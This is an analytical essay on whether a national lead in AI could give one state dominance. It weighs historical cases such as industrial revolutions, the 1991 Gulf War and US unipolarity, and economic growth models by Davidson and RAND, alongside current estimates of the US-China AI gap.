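A country can invent a technology without gaining much from it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that broad adoption, more than first invention, decided past technological rivalries. He explains in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that his argument is about general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which almost every part of an economy can use. The largest gains from these technologies come when ordinary firms have enough engineers to apply them.

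Ding's main evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. Britain led the first because it had many trained mechanics, and because its mechanics, scientists and businesses were well connected. In the second, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States spread machine tools and basic chemical processes across many industries and became the most productive economy. In the third, Japan dominated consumer electronics, but American firms put computers to wider use. Japan's economy reached at most about 71% of the size of America's, in the early 1990s. Ding expects the United States to have an advantage over China in adopting AI because it is better placed to spread AI engineers throughout its economy.

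Ding calls this process diffusion. Broad adoption at home enlarges a state's lead, but "diffusion" can also mean the spread of the leader's technology to its rivals, which shrinks the lead.

Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) debate the theory with Ding in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Drezner objects that the theory can explain the past but is of little use for the future, because nobody can tell in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Ding replies that patents offer an early indication, since researchers can count how many fields use a technology's vocabulary. Kang thinks Japan's population, far smaller than that of the United States, held it back, and that its culture, including complacency and an unwillingness to reform the economy, held it back even more. Such explanations are hard to rule out with only three revolutions to compare.

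None of the productivity leaders in these cases went on to control the other great powers, which is the most important fact here for a forecast of AI dominance. Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that his book explains Britain's lead in productivity and doesn't try to explain its whole rise as a great power. The cases are evidence of changes in economic rank, usually over decades.

AI may not follow this pattern. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI could drive its own adoption by replacing workers and copying itself, so that firms wouldn't have to wait for a generation of engineers to be trained. A state also might not need broad adoption. If one laboratory's AI could disable a rival's nuclear command systems, the number of factories using AI would hardly matter. Ding's argument applies better to an advantage that depends on mass production, such as thousands of missile interceptors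 or millions of drones.

### The Gulf War

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a 20- to 30-year lead in military technology can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. According to *Situational Awareness*, the US-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, because AI would compress decades of military research into a few years.

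Military analysts disagree about how much of this result to credit to technology. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, rejected the standard explanations, which credited either American technology or Iraqi weakness. His alternative, restated in the Institute for Defense Analyses' *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), was that skill and technology each made the other more effective. Ashbrook's *Transformation* summarises the argument as saying that the coalition's better weapons mainly let it exploit Iraqi mistakes. For example, many Iraqi crews piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles gave little protection and made the tanks easier to spot. US Marines used tanks of a much older design than the army's and also lost very few.

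Rochlin and Demchak describe a related warning from critics of high-tech weapons, who said the war resembled a structured training exercise after the first few days.

If Biddle is right, the same technological lead would help less against an opponent more skilful than Iraq. But AI could supply some of the skill itself, by planning operations and controlling weapons.

The bigger weakness in Aschenbrenner's comparison is that equipping an army takes years. By 1991 the United States had spent years building its stealth aircraft and guided bombs and training people to use them. To gain a similar advantage from a three-year lead in AI, a state would have to design new weapons, produce them in quantity and learn to fight with them before its rivals caught up. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to make this possible, so the comparison depends on how soon those factories can be built.

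In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was a regional power without nuclear weapons, and no great power fought on its side. The coalition also wasn't seeking dominance, and it left Saddam Hussein in office after freeing Kuwait. The case supports forecasting a quick victory over a weaker state, but it is poor evidence that the winner could control a great power.

### The United States after 1991

The Soviet collapse left the United States without an equal. In the early 2000s it accounted for almost half the world's military spending, and no coalition formed against it. Its leaders wanted influence. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Less than Splendid Little War* quotes President George H. W. Bush and his adviser Brent Scowcroft on the need to keep "the strings of control tightly" in American hands.

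But the United States gained no control over Russia or China and didn't try to conquer either country, both of which could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. It also let its economic lead over China shrink. Wei and Solingen point out that it accepted the spread of its technology to China for several decades. By Ding's figures, China's economy is now about 65% as large as America's.

This case has the background conditions closest to those of a future American AI lead, with the same leader, the same nuclear-armed rivals and the same oceans between them. It supports a forecast of a unipolar system without hegemony over the other great powers. But the American lead was smaller than the one Aschenbrenner expects, and it compounded weakly, if at all. As with the American nuclear monopoly, the leader never made a determined bid for control, so we can't observe what would have happened if it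 had.

### Weighting the cases by resemblance

None of these cases matches an AI lead on all five features. Similarity weighting is a way to use them all without treating them as equally relevant. The forecaster gives each case a score s between 0, for no relevant resemblance, and 1, for a perfect match. If y is 1 for a case that ended in dominance and 0 for one that didn't, the estimated chance of dominance is the weighted frequency

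Σsy / Σs.

The table applies this to five of the outcomes, with invented scores. It leaves out the Gulf War, which was a single campaign and didn't settle who controlled a state system.

| Case | Dominance? | Starting scores | Spain raised to 0.9 | Only Spain scores high | Only the United States scores high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Spain in the Americas | Yes | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
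| Portugal in the Indian Ocean | No | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Industrial Britain | No | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| United States after 1991 | No | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weighted frequency | | 29% | 45% | 77% | 15% |
| Effective sample size | | 4.2 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With the starting scores, the two cases of dominance add up to 0.7 out of 2.4, or 29%. A forecaster who reads Kokotajlo and raises Spain's score from 0.2 to 0.9 gets 1.4 out of 3.1, or 45%, without learning of any new case. Both percentages are chances of dominance over the full length of a lead. The chance over 20 years could be much lower, since Qin needed 135 years.

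A forecaster who knows how every case ended can easily pick features that favour one answer. A feature that has nothing to do with dominance, and is equally likely to be present or absent in each case, still has a 1 in 16 chance of perfectly separating the two cases of dominance from the other three. Someone who considers 20 such features has a 72% chance of finding at least one that separates them.

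Sensible features are open to the same bias, because scholars describe a case with its outcome in mind. Qin's rivals look divided partly because they lost. In 247 BCE an alliance under a single commander pushed Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the commander wanted the throne, and the king of Wei dismissed him. Hui thinks unification became more or less inevitable only after the dismissal. If the king had ignored the rumour, historians might now cite the Warring States as an example of rivals who united in time.

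The choice of cases can also be biased. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, cites Cortés, Pizarro, the Portuguese, the Normans, the Manchus and the British East India Company as precedents for a takeover. These cases show that small groups have sometimes overcome much larger societies, but we can't use them to estimate how often such groups succeed, because the list omits failed expeditions like Narváez's.

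Forecasters can reduce these biases by writing down their features and scores before calculating anything, and by testing the same features on state systems they haven't yet studied. Using scorers who don't know the outcomes would be better still, but almost everyone qualified to score Qin or the Aztecs knows what happened to them.

Strict scoring causes a different problem, which is that the estimate depends mostly on one case. In the last two columns, a forecaster decides that only one case closely resembles an AI lead and scores each of the others 0.1. The estimate is then 77% if that case is Spain and 15% if it is the United States. The effective sample size, which for weighted cases is (Σs)²/Σs², falls to about two, even before allowing for any dependence between the cases. Reichenbach's narrowest class has the same drawback, because requiring closer resemblance leaves fewer cases. Spain's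 conquests account for about 70% of the total weight in the 77% estimate, so a forecaster who thinks they depended on smallpox has little reason to accept it.

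## Can models of an AI lead replace the missing historical cases?

When the closest past cases are few and only loosely similar, a forecaster can try modeling an AI lead instead of counting cases. A model describes in equations how a lead grows or fades, so it can include things no past state had, such as AI that speeds up its own improvement. Two recent economic models address whether one economy could get so far ahead that the others never catch up. If it could, a state might become dominant without fighting a war.

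### When a larger economy grows faster

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) starts from ordinary exponential growth. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same rate, one that is eight times as large as the other today will still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson thinks this could change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can. A country can already use its output to build more machines, but it can't build more workers. With AGI and capable robots it could, and the extra workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson illustrates this with a hyperbolic path,

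Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is the time in years and k is a constant. An economy on this path grows at a rate of kY, so one that is twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose, with invented figures, that economy A produces 30 units a year, economy B produces 20, and k is 0.001. A starts out growing at 3% a year and B at 2%.

| Year | Output of A | Output of B | A's share of the total |
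|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| 20 | 75 | 33 | 69% |
| 30 | 300 | 50 | 86% |
| 33 | 3,000 | 59 | 98% |

B always reaches a given level of output about 17 years after A, but by the end A is growing so fast that 17 years makes an enormous difference in size. A few months after year 33, the formula gives A an infinite output, so any real economy would have to leave this path earlier, when it ran short of energy or materials. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

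### Trade, self-sufficiency and copying

When countries trade with one another, their growth is more like that of a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if the other countries traded among themselves, together they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. Davidson therefore concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

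Davidson uses the Industrial Revolution to show that the United States could get there. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now 1 to 3. An eightfold increase, to 8 to 3, would give the United States a little over 70% of world output. The same calculation gives China two thirds.

One of the model's most important inputs therefore comes from a single historical case that is not very close to the American one. Britain's rise took four centuries and began from a tiny share. The American ratio would have to triple to reach half of world output, and we can't judge from Britain's experience how likely that is. Britain also fits the hyperbolic path badly. China and India had far larger economies in 1500, so if size alone set the rate of growth, they would have pulled further ahead of Britain. Britain gained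 on them because its technology improved faster, which corresponds to a higher k in the equation. Even so, its growth didn't give it control over the other European great powers.

A group of countries could account for more than half of world output without any change in their shares. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce just over 50%. But if such a bloc outgrew the rest of the world, one state would be dominant only if it also controlled its partners.

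Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its former level. A country that had more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy doubled every year, it would make up the loss in less than two years. It could also withdraw from trade gradually. However, the claim that it would keep its majority after a sudden end to trade assumes that both sides lose equally. The other countries could still trade with one another, so they might lose less. If the leader had 60% of world output and fell to a third of its former size, while the others fell only to half, the two sides would have equal output.

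Davidson takes the problem of copying more seriously. Rivals can imitate technology that the leader has to invent, as Japan and China did when they grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Rivals can also train their AI on the answers of a model they pay to use and take apart any robot or chip they can buy.

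Preventing the leader's technology from spreading to other countries would be expensive. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a great deal by selling their services abroad. German factories might then build the new robots, and German engineers would learn how they work. To keep its lead, the American government would have to forbid sales that would make the country richer in the short run. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through "a concerted and well-coordinated effort to prevent technological diffusion". The United States and its allies would most likely do this by extending their export controls on AI chips. American policy currently has conflicting aims, since the White House also wants to establish "global dominance through technology exports".

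Copying would protect rivals less if AI sped up invention but not imitation. If rivals take two years to copy a product whose performance doubles every ten years, they are never far behind, but if its performance doubles every six months, the leader's latest version is 16 times as good by the time they finish. How much imitation speeds up will depend on how good the rivals' own AI is.

Even a country that outgrew the rest might lose its lead once it reached the limits of technology and the others caught up. Davidson thinks it could keep its lead by claiming resources in space while ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth.

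### A model with several feedback loops

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), by an economist at the American research organisation RAND, presents a more detailed model. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a self-reinforcing lead, where no policy open to the follower can restore the balance in time. The model has a leader and a follower, each a country or a bloc. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware they have to run it. These gaps, along with differences in other capital, determine the gap in income.

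Leaving out the hardware and the initial head start, the core of the model is a pair of equations:

dx/dt = λx + βz

dz/dt = ρx + δz

Here x is the gap in quality and z is the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale. The numbers λ and δ are the rates at which each gap would widen by itself, or close if the rate is negative. β is the effect of use on quality, which arises because companies learn from running AI on real work, and ρ is the effect of quality on use, which arises because customers adopt better AI sooner.

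Suppose the two gaps start out equal, and each would shrink by 20% a year on its own (λ = δ = −0.2). If β and ρ are both 0.1, each gap adds 10% a year to the other, and both still shrink. If β and ρ are both 0.3, each adds 30%, and both gaps grow by about 10% a year. In general, when λ and δ are negative, the lead grows if βρ is greater than λδ. A leader can therefore pull away even while its rivals copy its technology. Sytsma calls this loop, in which each gap adds to the other, a development flywheel.

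In a second loop, the richer side buys more chips, runs more AI, learns more from it and becomes richer still. The third is an intelligence explosion, in which λ is positive because better AI is better at improving AI.

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. Each run covers 20 years and gives the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In about 21% of runs, the conditions favoured the follower catching up. In 28%, the lead was self-reinforcing but grew slowly, leaving the leader about 30% richer on average after 20 years. In the remaining 51%, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's.

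A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common. When investment responded quickly to new opportunities, the share of runs with a 100-fold gap rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a two-year one. But the share in which the lead tended to fade stayed near 20%, because fading depends on the feedback loops, not the length of the head start.

Sytsma also tested two policies the follower could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. In the stronger one, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of new capacity. The most forceful version of this policy prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of the cases with one. Acting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. The weaker policy, which tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, prevented the gap in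 at most 19% of the cases without an explosion and in almost none of the cases with one.

Sytsma concludes from these results that the timing of the follower's action may matter more than its force. That fits the intelligence explosions better than the other cases. In those other cases, the weakest version of the stronger policy succeeded only 30% of the time, and the most forceful version did about equally well across a range of early starting dates. The policy is a form of balancing, and it requires the follower to have something the leader needs. China could withhold rare earths, for example, but the United States and its allies control most of the bottlenecks in making advanced chips.

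### Why 51% of runs is not a 51% chance

The share of runs that end in a 100-fold gap depends on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the numbers. Sytsma drew λ from between −0.30 and 0.50, with every value equally likely. Five eighths of that range is above zero, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs had an intelligence explosion built in.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. Roughly 78% of the runs with an intelligence explosion reached the gap, compared with about 5% of the runs without one. Readers who disagree with Sytsma's range can use these two rates to work out their own share of runs that reach the gap.

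| Chance of an intelligence explosion | Resulting share of runs with a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 51% |
| 90% | 70% |

The table leaves all the other ranges unchanged, and a reader could dispute those too. It also depends on Sytsma's assumptions that AGI exists and that its owners can control it.

The upper limit of 0.50 depends on a guess about diffusion. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automated research would make AI software improve about four times as fast as it does now. He then assumes that half of that improvement matters for the economy, and that a quarter of the leader's advantage survives after rivals have copied what they can. If only a tenth survived, the upper limit would be about 0.2, and the proportion of runs with an intelligence explosion would fall from 62.5% to about 41%. We can use the model to work out the consequences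 of a given rate of copying, but not to predict the rate.

As with the simulation of how states formed in Europe and China, more runs would make the percentage more precise but no more likely to be right. Sytsma presents the results as a guide to which forces matter, not as a forecast, and they are more useful that way. They suggest that anyone judging whether a lead will last should check whether AI is speeding up AI research before considering the size of the lead.

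The equations allow a gap to grow without limit, a simplification that makes extreme outcomes more likely. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, some of these runaway leads would level off at a very large size.

### How large is the lead now?

Current evidence on the three gaps in the RAND model is mixed. The hardware gap is very large. In November 2026, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had about 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Chinese site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, rising to 141,000 in early 2028.

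Comparing two sites exaggerates the difference between the countries. Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. That seven-to-one ratio is about the largest hardware lead that the head start alone can produce in Sytsma's simulations. The gap may widen, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips. Smuggling has reduced China's disadvantage. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total computing capacity at the end of 2025.

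Revenue gives a rough idea of the gap in use between Chinese and American AI. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. This probably overstates the gap in use, because Chinese companies charge less and let people download many of their models for free.

The gap in quality is much smaller. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the best models. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that recent open models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind in computer security. The lag had been six to ten months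 for most of 2025.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in one set of coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But by late November, Ahmed was warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that export controls and a crackdown on training with American models' answers could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

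Some reports give the AI gap between the US and China as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3%, and Caixin Global (2026) reports a figure of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index. Even gaps this small are compatible with a lag of several months, because a few points can represent a good deal of progress when the best models all score close together on a test.

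A seven-month lead matters more when growth is faster. If the follower is on the same path as the leader but seven months behind, the leader's output is about 1.5 times the follower's when output doubles every year, and 128 times when it doubles every month. Davidson expects the stock of machines and factories to double about once a year soon after AGI, though much faster growth may be possible later.

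The record since 2023 is some evidence against a strongly positive λ so far. In April 2026 the best Chinese models were about as far behind as they had been on average over the previous three years, even though Chinese developers had far less hardware. But the record is weaker evidence about a future in which AI does most AI research, because the leader could then use its extra chips to run many more automated researchers.

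### What the equations leave out

A forecaster can add AI researchers to a model, or change the rate of copying while holding everything else fixed, which no historian can do with Rome or Qin. Forecasters can also use the two models to decide what to measure. If the lag between American and Chinese AI began to grow steadily as AI took over more research, that would be a reason to raise the estimated chance of dominance, even without another historical case.

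However, neither model includes war. Davidson deliberately sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop a leader from outgrowing them. In the worked example, economy A needs 30 years to go from 60% to 86% of total output, which gives a rival plenty of time to notice and attack. Faster growth would leave rivals less time but might also frighten them more.

Both models assume that the leader has the political will to keep its lead. Its government would have to keep blocking profitable exports for years, against the wishes of its own companies and perhaps its allies. Britain tried to keep its machines and skilled workers at home during the Industrial Revolution and failed. The leader could also collapse from within, as Assyria did more than once, but neither model includes that possibility. The RAND model has only two sides, so weaker states can't form a new alliance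 against the leader.

Even a runaway economic lead might not give a state control over the others. Sytsma leaves that question open, saying it depends on institutions, deterrence and leaders' choices. North Korea, for example, has long resisted pressure from the far richer United States.

A forecaster who uses these models therefore has to multiply the chance of a runaway lead by the chance that such a lead produces political control. With a 25% chance of an intelligence explosion, the table above gives a 24% chance of a 100-fold gap within 20 years of AGI. If the chance of control given such a gap were 10%, an invented figure, the chance of dominance by this route would be 2.4%, and lower after allowing for the chance that AGI comes late or never. Growth models can't be used to estimate the chance of control, and the best evidence for it is still how nuclear-armed states have responded to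 much richer rivals.
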